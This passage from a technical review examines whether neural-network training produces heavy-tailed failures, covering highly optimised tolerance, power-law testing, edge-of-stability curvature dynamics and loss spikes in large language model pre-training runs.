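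*Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics* (2021) also argues that the variance of the noise is finite for natural images. The critics are probably right about image networks with large batches, although a third of the weights in Xie and colleagues' test fitted neither description. But their result does not rule out the multiplication mechanism, which needs only Gaussian data. That mechanism acts through the movement of the weights, and Xie and colleagues held the weights fixed.

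Papers from 2025 and 2026 extend the theory but do not resolve the dispute. *Global Dynamics of Heavy-Tailed SGDs in Nonconvex Loss Landscape* (2025) describes a training method that multiplies the gradient noise by a random number with a power-law tail. This helps explain the effects of heavy-tailed noise, but does not show whether ordinary training has it. *Statistical Inference for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) develops methods for the case of infinite variance, and its review of earlier work supports the role of learning rate and batch size. *High-Probability Guarantees for SGD under β-Heavy-Tailed Gradient Noise* (2026) covers noise whose tail falls between a stretched exponential and a power law, such as the lognormal. If real noise is like this, extreme batches are more common than under a bell curve, but the variance is still finite.

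### Spending a fixed budget on protection

A different mechanism applies to systems designed by people or shaped by evolution. Carlson and Doyle argue in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* that minimising average losses can itself create a heavy tail. Doyle and Carlson (2000) give the simplest derivation in *Power Laws, Highly Optimized Tolerance, and Generalized Source Coding*.

Suppose a system faces many types of disturbance. Type i occurs with probability p_i, and a designer who spends resources r_i on it limits the loss to r_i^(−β). The total budget is fixed, and the designer wants to minimise the expected loss, which is the sum of p_i × r_i^(−β) over all the types. At the best allocation, moving a little of the budget from one type to another cannot help. The benefit of a little more spending, β × p_i × r_i^(−β−1), must therefore be the same for every type. This gives

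r_i ∝ p_i^(1/(1+β))

loss_i ∝ p_i^(−β/(1+β))

With β = 1, resources are proportional to the square root of the probability, and losses to its inverse. Take three types of disturbance:

| Relative probability | Resources | Loss | Contribution to expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/100 | 1/10 | 10 | 1/10 |
| 1/10,000 | 1/100 | 100 | 1/100 |

If the designer had divided the same budget equally, each type would have caused a loss of about 2.7. The best allocation cuts the expected loss by about 59%, but raises the largest loss from about 2.7 to 100. The designer has made no mistake, since spending more on the rarest type would increase the expected loss.

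Deriving a tail exponent from this relation requires assuming how many types there are at each level of probability. If probabilities fall by a constant factor from one type to the next, as in the table, then a = 1 + 1/β, which is 2 here. Doyle and Carlson treat p as a density over sizes and get a = 1/β, which is 1. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*, Manning, Carlson and Doyle found both values in a single one-dimensional model, with a = 2 for small events and a = 1 for large ones.

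*Re-inventing Willis* objects that Carlson and Doyle obtain their power law only by assuming other power laws, such as the one relating losses to resources. This is a fair criticism of the exact exponents. But the disturbances need not follow a power law. In Carlson and Doyle's simulations, the disturbances followed the tail of a bell curve, and the losses still had a power-law tail.

### Why this may suit a trained network

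Training resembles the designer's problem because it lowers the average loss over a set of examples using a limited number of weights and training steps. Common kinds of example contribute most to the average, so training should reduce errors on them first and leave larger errors on rare kinds. This pattern requires no feedback toward a critical point, and further training on the same mixture of examples would not remove it.

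The analogy is imperfect because Doyle and Carlson assume that resources spent on one type of event do not help with the others, whereas much of what a network learns from common examples also helps with rare ones. This should make the tail lighter than the formula predicts. Gradient descent may also stop far from the best allocation. Finally, training loss differs from harm, so a heavy tail in one does not guarantee a heavy tail in the other.

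If the mechanism operates, developers can change the tail by changing the objective. If the designer in the example minimises the average squared loss instead, then with β = 1 losses grow as p^(−1/3), so an event 10,000 times rarer causes about 22 times the loss, not 100 times. Manning and colleagues note that objectives which weight large events heavily can cut the power law off altogether. Either change raises the average loss.

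### How optimised systems differ from critical ones

Carlson and Doyle illustrate the differences with a model forest on a grid of 32 × 32 cells. A spark lands on one cell, and if that cell has a tree, the fire burns it and every tree connected to it. They compare forests planted at random with forests in which they add trees one at a time, always where a tree most increases the expected number of surviving trees.

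When trees are placed at random, fire sizes follow a power law only near a critical density. The optimised forests grew past this density to much higher ones, and their fire sizes had power-law tails over a range of densities. These forests consisted of compact blocks of trees separated by firebreaks, with small blocks where sparks were common and large blocks where they were rare. Although they contained more trees, their fires were much smaller on average than those in forests with randomly placed trees.

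This protection depends on sparks landing where the designer expected them. If a forest is optimised for sparks that follow a bell curve but they land evenly across the grid, large fires become more common than small ones. A single tree in a firebreak can also let a fire cross it. Neither change has much effect on the distribution of fires in a random forest at its critical density.

| | Self-organised criticality | Highly optimised tolerance |
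|---|---|---|
| Trigger of the largest failures | The same ordinary events that trigger small ones | Events that were rare or absent when the system took shape |
| Internal structure | Irregular, and similar at different scales | Specialised, with barriers that match the expected disturbances |
| A new mixture of triggers | Little effect on failure sizes | Large failures can become common |
| A small defect | Little effect on failure sizes | Can defeat a barrier |
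| More spatial dimensions | Lighter tail | Heavier tail |

Researchers could test these predictions by checking whether the inputs that caused a trained network's worst errors were rare in the training data. They could then change the mixture of inputs without retraining the network. If the network is critical, the distribution of error sizes should stay roughly the same, and ordinary inputs should cause many of the worst errors.

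The evidence from other designed systems fits either account. *Not Normal* collects tail exponents of about 1.5 to 2 for the size of power grid failures and about 0.7 for the severity of nuclear accidents. Heavy tails evidently occur even in carefully engineered systems, but we cannot identify their cause from the exponents alone. Doyle and Carlson reported that their theory agreed closely with data on wildfires, for which it predicts a = 1/2 and a standard self-organised critical model gives about 0.15. They acknowledged that nobody had optimised those forests as the theory describes.

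### Mixtures and heavy-tailed inputs

Pooling different kinds of event can also create a power law. Suppose that the failures on each task follow an exponential law, P(size > s) = e^(−ks), but k differs between tasks and itself follows an exponential law with mean 1. Averaging over the tasks gives

P(size > s) = 1/(1 + s)

This is a power law with a = 1 for large s, although no single task has a heavy tail. Researchers who combine failures from many tasks or models should therefore check whether the tail remains in each one separately.

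The simplest explanation is that the input was already heavy-tailed. If a failure's size is proportional to the input raised to the power m, and the input has tail exponent a, the failures have tail exponent a/m. Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues note that heavy-tailed data automatically give SGD heavy-tailed weights, which is why they chose light-tailed data for their proofs. Language is an obvious source of heavy-tailed input, because a few words are extremely common and most are very rare. The number of times each distinct word appears in *Moby-Dick* has a tail exponent of about 0.95.

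### How to test for a power law

That estimate comes from *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007), which sets out a standard three-step procedure for deciding whether data follow a power law.

1. Fit the power law. For each possible lower cut-off s_min, estimate a by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the exponent that makes the observed sizes most probable (the formula given earlier does this). Then measure the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the data above s_min and the fitted curve, and keep the cut-off with the smallest gap.
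2. Test the fit. Generate about 2,500 artificial data sets that follow the fitted power law above s_min and resemble the real data below it. Repeat the first step on each of them. The p-value is the share of artificial data sets with a larger gap than the real one, and a value of 0.1 or less rules out the power law.
3. Compare it with rivals. Calculate how probable the same data are under a lognormal, a stretched exponential and any other plausible distribution. The logarithm of the ratio of the two likelihoods shows which distribution fits better, and a further significance test shows whether the difference could be due to chance.

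The choice of the cut-off s_min matters because few real quantities follow a power law at all sizes. A cut-off that is too low brings data from outside the tail into the estimate of a, while one that is too high leaves few data to estimate it from. In tests on artificial data, Clauset and colleagues needed about 1,000 observations above the cut-off to locate it well.

The second step is necessary because maximum likelihood will fit a power law to any data and does not indicate when the fit is bad. The third is necessary because a high p-value shows only that a power law is possible. A lognormal may fit equally well, and the two can give very different predictions about events larger than any in the record.

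Fitting a straight line on logarithmic axes can give the wrong exponent, as Newman showed with artificial data. Data can also look straight on these axes without following a power law. Clauset and colleagues drew 100 values each from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential, and all three samples looked roughly straight. With so few values, even the goodness-of-fit test could not reject a power law for the lognormal and exponential samples.

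They then applied the procedure to 24 real data sets that researchers had thought might follow power laws. They ruled out a pure power law for seven, including wildfires and earthquakes. They rated the support as good only for word counts, and even there the comparison with the lognormal was inconclusive. The lognormal was a possible alternative for almost every data set. A few dozen failures of a neural network are therefore rarely enough to establish a power law, though they may be enough to show that large failures are more common than they would be under an exponential law.

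The rival distributions should also include a power law with an exponential cut-off at large sizes, because a quasi-critical system would produce one. Clauset and colleagues found that it fitted clearly better than a pure power law for almost a dozen of their data sets, including earthquakes and solar flares. But limited resources or bounded inputs can also cut off a tail, and a long record from a multiplicative process could pass all three steps. To make a case for criticality, researchers would also have to show that the cut-off grows with system size as finite-size scaling requires.

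## Training holds curvature at the limit of stable steps

The best evidence for the instability claim comes from sharpness, which training tends to raise to the limit of stable steps and hold there.

### Where the limit comes from

Near the bottom of a valley, the loss along any one direction is roughly a parabola. If its curvature is h and the weights lie a distance e from the bottom, the slope is he, and a step of gradient descent gives

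new e = e − ηhe = (1 − ηh) × e

Each step therefore multiplies the error by 1 − ηh. When ηh is between 1 and 2, the step overshoots the bottom but lands closer to it than before. When ηh exceeds 2, the step lands further away and the next one is longer, so steps are stable only if h is below 2/η.

With η = 0.01, the limit is 200. At a curvature of 190, the factor is −0.9, and the error shrinks to a tenth of its size in about 22 steps. At 210, the factor is −1.1, and the error grows tenfold in about 24 steps, changing sign each time. On a surface of this shape, training diverges if the curvature in even one direction is above the limit, so the sharpness matters more than the average curvature.

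Cohen and colleagues found that full-batch gradient descent on neural networks usually ends up at this limit. In one experiment they trained a small network on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, with η = 0.01. The sharpness rose until it reached the limit of 200. The weights then began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, a little further each time, and after about 215 steps the swings were large enough to make the loss jump. The loss then came down again, whereas on a parabola it would have kept growing. It continued to fall unevenly while the sharpness stayed close to 200.

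They call the initial rise progressive sharpening and the state that follows it the edge of stability. To find out what held the sharpness at its plateau, they trained a network at η = 2/200 until it reached the edge, at a sharpness of about 200, and then cut the learning rate to 2/300. The sharpness immediately rose again and stopped at the new limit of 300. This is good evidence of drift, because nobody had set the sharpness to either value.

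In an image network called VGG, trained with steps small enough never to reach the limit, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to about 2,228. Any learning rate above about 0.0009 should therefore bring that network to the edge at some point. Developers could avoid the edge with lower rates, but training would be slow. In one of Cohen and colleagues' comparisons, training took 3,700 steps at a rate low enough to avoid the edge, and 1,000 at a higher rate.

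### How the curvature regulates itself

A parabola has the same curvature everywhere, so it cannot explain why training survives at the edge. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, added the next term of the approximation, which describes how the curvature changes from place to place. Let x be the distance from the valley floor along the sharpest direction, and y the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. Each step then gives, approximately,

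new x = −(1 + ηy) × x

new y = y + η × (g − rx²/2)

where g measures how strongly ordinary descent raises the sharpness, and r how strongly the swings lower it. The swings have this effect because the slopes at their two ends do not quite cancel. The remainder pushes the weights toward lower curvature, and it grows with the square of the swing.

Take η = 0.01, g = 10 and r = 2,000. The cycle has four stages:

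1. While the swings are tiny, the sharpness rises by about 0.1 per step.
2. Above 200 the swings grow. At a sharpness of 210, each is 10% larger than the one before.
3. Once x exceeds √(2g/r), which is 0.1 here, the sharpness starts to fall. At x = 0.2 it loses 0.3 per step.
4. Below 200 the swings shrink. When x is back under 0.1, the sharpness begins to rise again.

Damian and colleagues call this self-stabilisation, and their predictions matched the loss and sharpness they measured in several standard networks. They note that the equations are a form of the predator-prey model from ecology, with the swings as predators and the sharpness as prey. But their analysis assumes progressive sharpening and allows only one unstable direction at a time.

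Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, objects that such accounts describe what happens near the edge without explaining why training gets there from any starting point. His own argument uses an exact formula. If a step has length d and the average curvature along it is c (with more weight on its beginning), then

change in loss = −(d²/2) × (2/η − c)

The loss can fall only by a limited amount. If the steps do not shrink to zero, the sum of d² grows without limit, so the average of c, weighted by d², must approach 2/η from below or exceed it. For example, if η = 0.01, the loss has fallen by 2, and the squared step lengths add up to 1, then this average is 196, slightly below 2/η = 200.

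This elegant result explains less than it may appear to, because nothing forces the curvature up when a run settles smoothly into a wide valley. The steps in such a run keep shrinking, and the sum of d² stays finite. The result also concerns curvature along the steps, which can be lower than the sharpness.

Other researchers have modelled the jagged path of gradient descent with smooth equations. Central Flow follows the centre of the path's swings and imposes the limit on sharpness as a constraint. The later *Edge Flow* (Marion, 2026) tracks the centre, direction and size of the swings with three coupled equations, and the limit emerges from their interaction. In Marion's experiments, these equations reproduced the first overshoot of the sharpness and the damped oscillation that followed, which another model, Rod Flow, does not reproduce. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*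 (2026) connects these models with Litman's approach.

Self-stabilisation may not explain every case. *Mirror Descent at the Edge of Stability* (2026) studies mirror descent, a family of methods that measure distances between weights differently from gradient descent. With an adapted definition of sharpness, these methods also reach 2/η across several architectures. But in the equations for these methods, the swings do not always reduce the sharpness, and it remains unclear whether training real networks ever reaches the regions where this feedback would fail.

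### When sharpness rises and when it does not

Nobody has fully explained progressive sharpening, but researchers know more about when it occurs. Cohen and colleagues saw less of it in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, sharpness tends to drop near the end of training, as the network's predicted probabilities move closer to 0 or 1.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 with ten optimisers, which are rules for turning slopes into steps, and with learning rates from one ten-millionth to 1. At low rates, the final sharpness was below its starting value and fell further as the rate increased. At middle rates, it rose with the rate. At high rates, it followed the stability limit, falling in inverse proportion to the rate. When they corrected for the overall scale of each optimiser's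 steps, the ten curves of final sharpness against learning rate nearly coincided until they reached the stability limit. The shape of the curves differed between types of network.

The network and its task therefore seem to determine how sharpness develops, while the optimiser sets its limit. The low-rate regime partly reflects short training, since every run had 200,000 steps, which cover only the beginning of training when the steps are tiny. At very high rates, the limit can be below the starting sharpness, so training must reduce sharpness to become stable. Progressive sharpening is thus common but not universal, and a network can reach the limit from above or below.

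### Mini-batches

With mini-batches the sharpness settles below 2/η, and smaller batches keep it lower. In *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, Andreyev and Beneventano (2024) measured the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's gradient, then averaged the results with more weight on batches with larger gradients. In small image networks this average, which they call Batch Sharpness, rose to 2/η and stayed there, whatever the batch size.

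A ratio close to 2/η does not establish that training is at an edge. Mini-batch training always oscillates, because each batch pulls the weights in a slightly different direction, and Andreyev and Beneventano show that this alone brings another ratio of curvature to slope close to 2/η, even in a flat valley. They distinguished oscillation caused by noise from oscillation caused by curvature by raising the learning rate or shrinking the batch during a run. Oscillation caused by noise alone grows somewhat and settles again, while oscillation caused by curvature quickly drives the weights out of the valley. In their tests, the weights left the valley only when Batch Sharpness had already reached 2/η, so it indicates instability much better than the other ratio does.

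The lower sharpness follows from the feedback described above. Noise adds η²s² to the average squared swing at every step, where s² is the variance of the noise along the sharpest direction. The average squared swing still has to be 2g/r for the sharpness to stay level, so the curvature must damp the swings enough to cancel what the noise adds. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, derive the resulting gap:

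sharpness ≈ 2/η − ηrs²/(4g)

The noise variance is roughly inversely proportional to batch size, so halving the batch should about double the gap. Liao and colleagues report that the formula matched their measurements on three types of image network. *Stochastic learning flow* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from equations for the mean and spread of the weights. In those equations, the edge is a balance point that batch noise shifts downward.

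### Momentum and adaptive optimisers

Momentum, which carries part of the previous step into the next, changes the limit. Cohen and colleagues give a limit of 3.8/η for the common type of momentum at a typical setting of 0.9, and the sharpness rose to the corresponding values in their experiments. For adaptive methods such as Adam, the relevant sharpness is measured after rescaling each weight to match its own step size. The usual version of Adam averages recent slopes, and with the same momentum setting, its limit is near 38/η.

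These formulas do not always predict the plateau. In *The Road Taken*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained one small network with full batches and a wide range of optimisers. The typical ratio of measured sharpness to the predicted limit was 0.95 to 0.97 for momentum, Adam and AdamW (a variant of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step). For plain gradient descent it rose from 0.90 to 1.62 as the learning rate increased, and for the older method AdaGrad it reached 21.

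A network that keeps training with sharpness at 21 times the limit is evidently not taking steps along its sharpest direction. When Lee and Lee used the curvature along the actual steps instead of sharpness, the typical ratios to the limit no longer rose much above 1. The edge of stability therefore seems real, but sharpness can be a poor measure of how close a network is to it.

The different signs of an edge can also occur separately. In the parabola, the curvature at which a step leaves the loss unchanged is also the curvature at which each step exactly reverses the last. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined a simplified version of Muon, an optimiser that makes updates similarly strong across directions within each layer. In language models with 22 million to 1 billion weights, a suitably defined sharpness still levelled off,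 but steps could leave the loss roughly unchanged without coming close to reversing one another. Anyone who claims that a network is at an instability therefore has to specify which one.

### Measurements in language models

Calculating the sharpness of a large language model takes a lot of computation. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) uses a substitute called critical sharpness, which is two divided by the smallest learning rate at which the next training step would raise the loss. Finding it usually takes only five or six evaluations of the loss.

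They applied it to saved checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights. This is the largest scale at which researchers have measured progressive sharpening. After an early drop, the critical sharpness rose throughout pre-training on 4 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) and through the shorter stage that followed. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) also reports rising curvature in a range of language models, using a measure of how much random noise in the weights changes their predictions.

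The OLMo-2 result shows that sharpness rose during training, but not that it reached the limit of stability. The learning rate fell for almost the whole run, which kept raising the limit, so sharpness could have been close to the limit or well below it. Kalra and colleagues observed a plateau at the limit only in smaller models that they trained themselves with a constant learning rate.

Cai and colleagues tested directly for the edge in language models with 43 million to 787 million weights, using more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 AdamW runs. From each checkpoint, they simulated further training at different learning rates on a quadratic approximation of the loss. They first compensated for directions of negative curvature, which would make the simulation diverge at any learning rate. In a typical case at the edge, the simulated weights stayed close to the checkpoint at 0.8 and 1.0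 times the actual learning rate but diverged at 1.2 times.

Many of the runs were at the edge for much of training, but there were three kinds of exception:

- **Small batches:** below a certain batch size, the simulations stayed bounded at every rate tested once the early phase was over.
- **Learning-rate cuts:** after a modest cut the edge could return, as in Cohen and colleagues' experiment, but after a large enough one it did not come back during the run.
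- **Very high rates:** at a peak rate of 0.04, the critical rate was on average only a tenth of the actual one. These runs continued beyond the edge and finished with a higher loss.

Learning-rate cuts matter most for the question of drift because developers usually lower the rate substantially before they finish training a model. The model's sharpness may then be at its highest, even though its training steps are further inside the stable region than earlier in training. On this evidence, language models often train near an instability but don't necessarily finish training there.

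### Which examples the edge affects

Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, tested how training at the edge of stability affects learning. They trained a network to tell cars from trucks and split the run into two copies when the sharpness reached 2/η. One copy continued at the same learning rate. The other used half the rate, which doubled the limit and kept that copy below the edge until its sharpness reached the new limit.

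After adjusting for step size, the copy at the edge learned unusual and deliberately mislabelled images faster, but typical images and those near the boundary between the two classes more slowly. It learned the unusual images faster only when they differed from the rest in a shared way, so that their slopes lined up with the sharpest direction. With cross-entropy loss, the advantage shifted to the mislabelled images.

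The experiment is close to the intervention needed to test the causal claim, because both copies had the same history up to the split. But it measured average losses for groups of 50 images, not the sizes of the largest failures. Where training at the edge speeds up learning on rare examples, it might even make the worst errors smaller, the opposite of what the causal claim predicts. The effect also weakened as the number of classes grew, so it may be slight in language models, which choose among thousands of possible tokens.

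### How far the likeness to a sandpile goes

The feedback closely resembles a sandpile's. In Damian and colleagues' equations, the squared swing grows at a rate proportional to its current size times the sharpness above the limit. The sharpness rises at a steady rate, less an amount proportional to the squared swing. If we read the squared swing as activity and the sharpness as the density of grains, these are Buendía and colleagues' two equations for the sandpile, without the term that damps high activity. Without damping, the system circles its balance point and does not settle there.

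But those equations describe only averages. The sandpile's power law comes from individual topplings that set off others, and training at the edge of stability has no obvious equivalent.

| Requirement | Training at the edge of stability |
|---|---|
| Slow drive | Present: each step raises the sharpness slightly |
| Threshold | Present: swings grow once the curvature exceeds the limit |
| Spreading rule | Not established: the swings involve one direction or a few |
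| Feedback | Present: large swings push the sharpness back down |

The main difference from a sandpile is the lack of a rule for how instability spreads. Several directions can be close to the limit at once, and instability in one might push others over it, but Damian and colleagues left this case to future work. The set point also differs, because a sandpile's critical density follows from its toppling rule, whereas the limit on sharpness depends on a learning rate that a developer chooses. This does not count against self-tuning, since sharpness reaches the limit for a wide range of rates, but the developer can move the limit at any time by changing the rate.

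The equations also give the swings a typical size. In the example with a limit of 200, if the swing measures 0.0001 when the sharpness passes the limit, it grows to about 0.41 and the sharpness peaks near 211. If the swing starts a thousand times smaller, the sharpness has longer to climb, but the swing reaches only about 0.56. The extra loss is proportional to the square of the swing, so it is less than twice as large in the second case.

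Raising the peak loss by a fixed amount thus requires dividing the starting value by a roughly fixed factor. If the starting value is random, and values very close to zero are not unusually common, the peaks are approximately exponentially distributed. Nothing in the equations makes the largest peak grow with the number of weights, which finite-size scaling would require.

This calculation assumes full batches, one unstable direction and constant values of g and r. If g and r vary widely during training, the peaks from a whole run could still have a heavy tail, just as pooling exponential distributions with different rates can produce a power law. Mini-batches could also produce a heavy tail through random multiplication. In both cases, self-stabilisation alone would not produce the heavy tail, and the tail would not be evidence of a critical state like the sandpile's.

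## Loss spikes during training and their sizes

Self-stabilisation alone should produce loss jumps of a typical size, but developers of language models also record jumps hundreds of times larger than the usual fluctuation. *K2-Horizon* counts the loss spikes in every pre-training run of its six models, including those in stretches of training that the team later discarded.

### How the team counted spikes

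The loss falls during training and also fluctuates from batch to batch, so a fixed threshold would mean different things at different times. The team instead calculated a score for every step:

z = (current loss − running median) / usual fluctuation

The running median covers the most recent 1% of the run. The usual fluctuation is 1.4826 times the median distance between recent losses and that running median, which equals the standard deviation if the fluctuations follow a bell curve. A few extreme losses hardly affect either median. A spike episode begins when z exceeds 5 and ends once z has stayed below 2 for three steps in a row.

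Engineers often resume a run from a checkpoint, a saved copy of its state, and discard the later steps. The team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps. It called a return to the latest checkpoint a restart and a return to an earlier one a rollback. The steps that led to the final model are the accepted trajectory, and the discarded steps are erased branches. Each model's name in the table gives its approximate size in billions of weights.

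| Model | Steps | Episodes on the accepted trajectory | Episodes on erased branches | Rollbacks | Rollbacks per 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 3.7B | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 7B | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 43 | 3.9 |
| 32B | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 13 | 1.2 |
| 36B | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 375B, phase 1 | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 29 | 13.8 |
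| 375B, phase 2 | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 11 | 4.6 |

The team describes the 7B and 375B runs as unstable and the other four as stable. The 7B and 32B models saw identical batches at every step, yet the 7B model had almost five times as many episodes, so the batches alone cannot explain the spikes.

If the team resumed a run several times and the same spike came back each time, every return counted as another episode. The 184 episodes on erased branches in phase 1 are therefore not all independent events.

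*K2-V2* (2025), which uses the same score, reports that an earlier 70-billion-weight model from the same team had the vast majority of its spikes in the first 40% of training. In the larger Horizon models, that share was between 43% and 67%, compared with 40% for an even spread. The team suspects that the learning rate explains the difference. It lowered the rate gradually through most of the earlier run, but held it at its peak in all the new runs except the 0.9B one, where 91% of episodes came in the first 40%. This fits the finding that large cuts in the learning rate move training away from the edge of stability, although the 0.9B model also differs from the others in size and data.

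### How large the spikes were

In phase 1 of the 375B run, half of the episodes on the accepted trajectory lasted four steps or fewer. The median episode peaked at a z of about 17 and the largest at about 950. One spike with a z of about 15 raised the loss from 0.89 to 1.07, so each unit of z corresponded to a rise of roughly 0.012. At that rate, the largest spike would have taken the loss to about 12, close to the 12.4 of a model that guessed uniformly among the 250,624 possible tokens.

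The team calls these sizes heavy-tailed but reports no fitted exponent and no comparison with other distributions. The median and maximum allow a rough check. If sizes followed an exponential distribution starting at the detection threshold of 5, with a median of 17, the largest of 83 episodes would typically be about 80. The observed maximum of 950 would be practically impossible under that distribution, so "heavy-tailed" is a fair description.

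A power law over the whole range also fits badly. With the same threshold and median, its tail exponent would be about 0.57, and the largest of 83 episodes would typically peak near 12,000. A power law that starts at the median would need an exponent of about 0.9 to produce a largest peak of 950, but that estimate depends almost entirely on one spike. A lognormal distribution could match the median and the largest peak equally well.

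The restarts and rollbacks also distort the tail. An automatic monitor checked every 30 minutes for ten consecutive steps on which the loss stayed above 0.97 and exceeded 1.2 at least once. If it found them, it resumed the run from a checkpoint before the spike. This tended to remove long spikes from the record but leave brief ones. One of the removed spikes took the loss from about 0.9 to 5.4 and kept it above 2 for 151 steps. In another, the loss reached about 18, which would be a z of roughly 1,400 if the usual fluctuation was still about 0.012. The largest spike on the accepted trajectory was therefore probably not the largest that occurred.

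The team has released the training logs, so other researchers can attempt a proper fit. They would have to count each repeated spike once and treat the size an interrupted spike had reached as a minimum. The seven rows of the table contain 977 episodes on accepted trajectories in total, close to the number Clauset and colleagues needed to locate the start of a power law. But pooling runs can itself create a heavy tail, so the fit would also have to hold within single runs.

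### What happened when the team rewound the run

Near step 199,555 of phase 1, the loss of the 375B model jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run resumed from step 199,500, and the loss spiked again at almost the same step. Of ten such attempts, six reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked within the next few steps. The team then resumed from step 196,000 instead, and the run passed that point without a spike.

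More spikes followed near steps 199,860, 199,900 and 200,520. The run resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times, and got past this stretch only after a rollback to step 200,000. The team deliberately left the monitor without a rule against returning to the same checkpoint, so that repeated failures would alert an engineer.

This episode resembles a sandpile in that whether a batch is harmless seems to depend on what came before it, as with a grain of sand. The network was fragile in the state it had reached at step 199,500, but not in a slightly different state at the same step. The trouble also returned a few hundred steps later, which fits a system that stays fragile until something relieves the strain. However, any network that trains close to an instability would behave like this, whatever the distribution of its spike sizes.

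The gradient norm (the overall length of the slope across all weights) gave little warning of spikes. The team used its values from preceding steps to model the chance that a spike would begin at each step. When the logarithm of the norm was one standard deviation higher over the last ten steps, the odds of a spike were 1.9 times as high in the first phase and 1.8 times as high in the second. Earlier values had no measurable effect. The rise in the last ten steps comes so close to the spike that it may already be part of it.

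Benchmark scores can also fall sharply without a loss spike, so a developer who watches only the loss would miss the drop. In a later stage of training, the 3.7B model's score fell by about 28 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and by about 15 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The training loss showed no corresponding spike, and both scores had recovered by the next tested checkpoint. The cause may be fairly trivial, since *K2-V2* attributes unstable GSM8K scores partly to changes in how the model formatted its answers, which the grading program then failed to read.

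Many spikes leave no lasting damage. The team let training of the earlier model continue through narrow spikes and rolled it back only after wide ones, which it had found sometimes hurt later test scores.

### A theorem on the size of spikes

Gess and Heydecker (2026), in *Large Spikes in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, derive a power law for spikes in a very simple network. It has one hidden layer of n units, takes a single number u as input and should always output 0. Training uses one example at a time. Let f be the network's output for an input of 1, so that the loss is proportional to f², and let h be a measure of curvature. Each step gives

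new f = (1 − ηhu² + η²u⁴f²/n) × f

new h = h − (ηu²f²/n) × (4 − ηhu²)

If the network is wide and f is small, the terms divided by n hardly matter. Each step then multiplies f by 1 − ηhu², which varies randomly with the example, as in Kesten's mechanism but without the additive term.

Take η = 0.3 and h = 4/3, and suppose that every input is either 1 or 3. An input of 1 multiplies f by 0.6 and an input of 3 multiplies it by −2.6. What happens depends on how often the larger input comes up:

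| Share of steps with an input of 3 | Chance that the loss reaches a high level L |
|---|---|
| 2 in 5 | Close to certain |
| 1 in 5 | Falls as L^(−1/2) |
| 1 in 10 | Falls as L^(−1) |

The top row is an example from Gess and Heydecker, and the others follow from their formula. They take the average of the logarithm of |1 − ηhu²|. If this is positive, a large spike is almost certain. If it is negative but some inputs still give a factor above 1 in size, the chance of reaching L falls as L^(−ϑ/2), where ϑ follows from the same rule as Kesten's tail exponent:

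E[|1 − ηhu²|^ϑ] = 1

If no input gives a factor above 1, there are no spikes. Full-batch gradient descent would be stable in all three rows of the table, so the spikes here come entirely from the random order of the examples.

The middle row has a tail exponent of 1/2, the same as a critical branching process, although nothing has brought this network to a critical point. The exponent is 1 if the large input appears half as often. An exponent near 1/2 in real spike data would therefore be weak evidence for criticality.

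The theorem also weakens finite-size scaling as a test for criticality. The power law holds only up to a loss of roughly n/η, where the terms divided by n start to matter and stop the growth. The largest spikes therefore grow in proportion to the network's width, much as they would in a critical system. Researchers who found this pattern would still have to rule out random multiplication, for instance by checking whether the exponent changes with the mixture of examples.

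A large spike also lowers the curvature h. Gess and Heydecker show that, apart from exponentially unlikely events, the curvature in their model can fall substantially only through such a spike. Self-organised criticality needs failures to lower the quantity that causes them, as spikes do here, but it also needs something to raise that quantity again, and nothing in the model does. In real networks, progressive sharpening could raise the curvature, and the two effects together might produce repeated spikes with power-law sizes. This is speculative, but it is probably the most promising mechanism by which the edge of stability could lead to heavy-tailed failures.

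Testing this idea by changing the learning rate could give confusing results. In another of their examples, the tail exponent for the loss is 0.19 when ηh is 2.60, 0.05 when it is 3.14 and 0.16 when it is 3.95, so lowering the learning rate to take ηh from 3.95 to 3.14 would make large spikes more likely. A cleaner test might be to repeat each example k times in a row before drawing the next, which should divide the exponent by k.

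The model differs greatly from a language model. It has a single hidden layer and one-dimensional inputs, its targets are all zero, and it trains by plain stochastic gradient descent with a batch size of 1. The main result is for a network without nonlinear units, though a version holds for a common type of nonlinear unit with specially chosen starting weights. The 375B model trained with AdamW on batches of 34 million tokens, which average out most of the randomness the theorem depends on. Gess and Heydecker suggest, in an informal argument, that a large network might behave like many such small ones side by side.

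### Adam's slow running average

Other explanations concern the details of how developers train language models. Adam divides each weight's step by the square root of v, a running average of that weight's squared slopes:

new v = β₂ × v + (1 − β₂) × slope²

The setting β₂ determines how many recent steps the average covers. A value of 0.999 covers roughly the last 1,000 steps, and 0.95 covers roughly the last 20.

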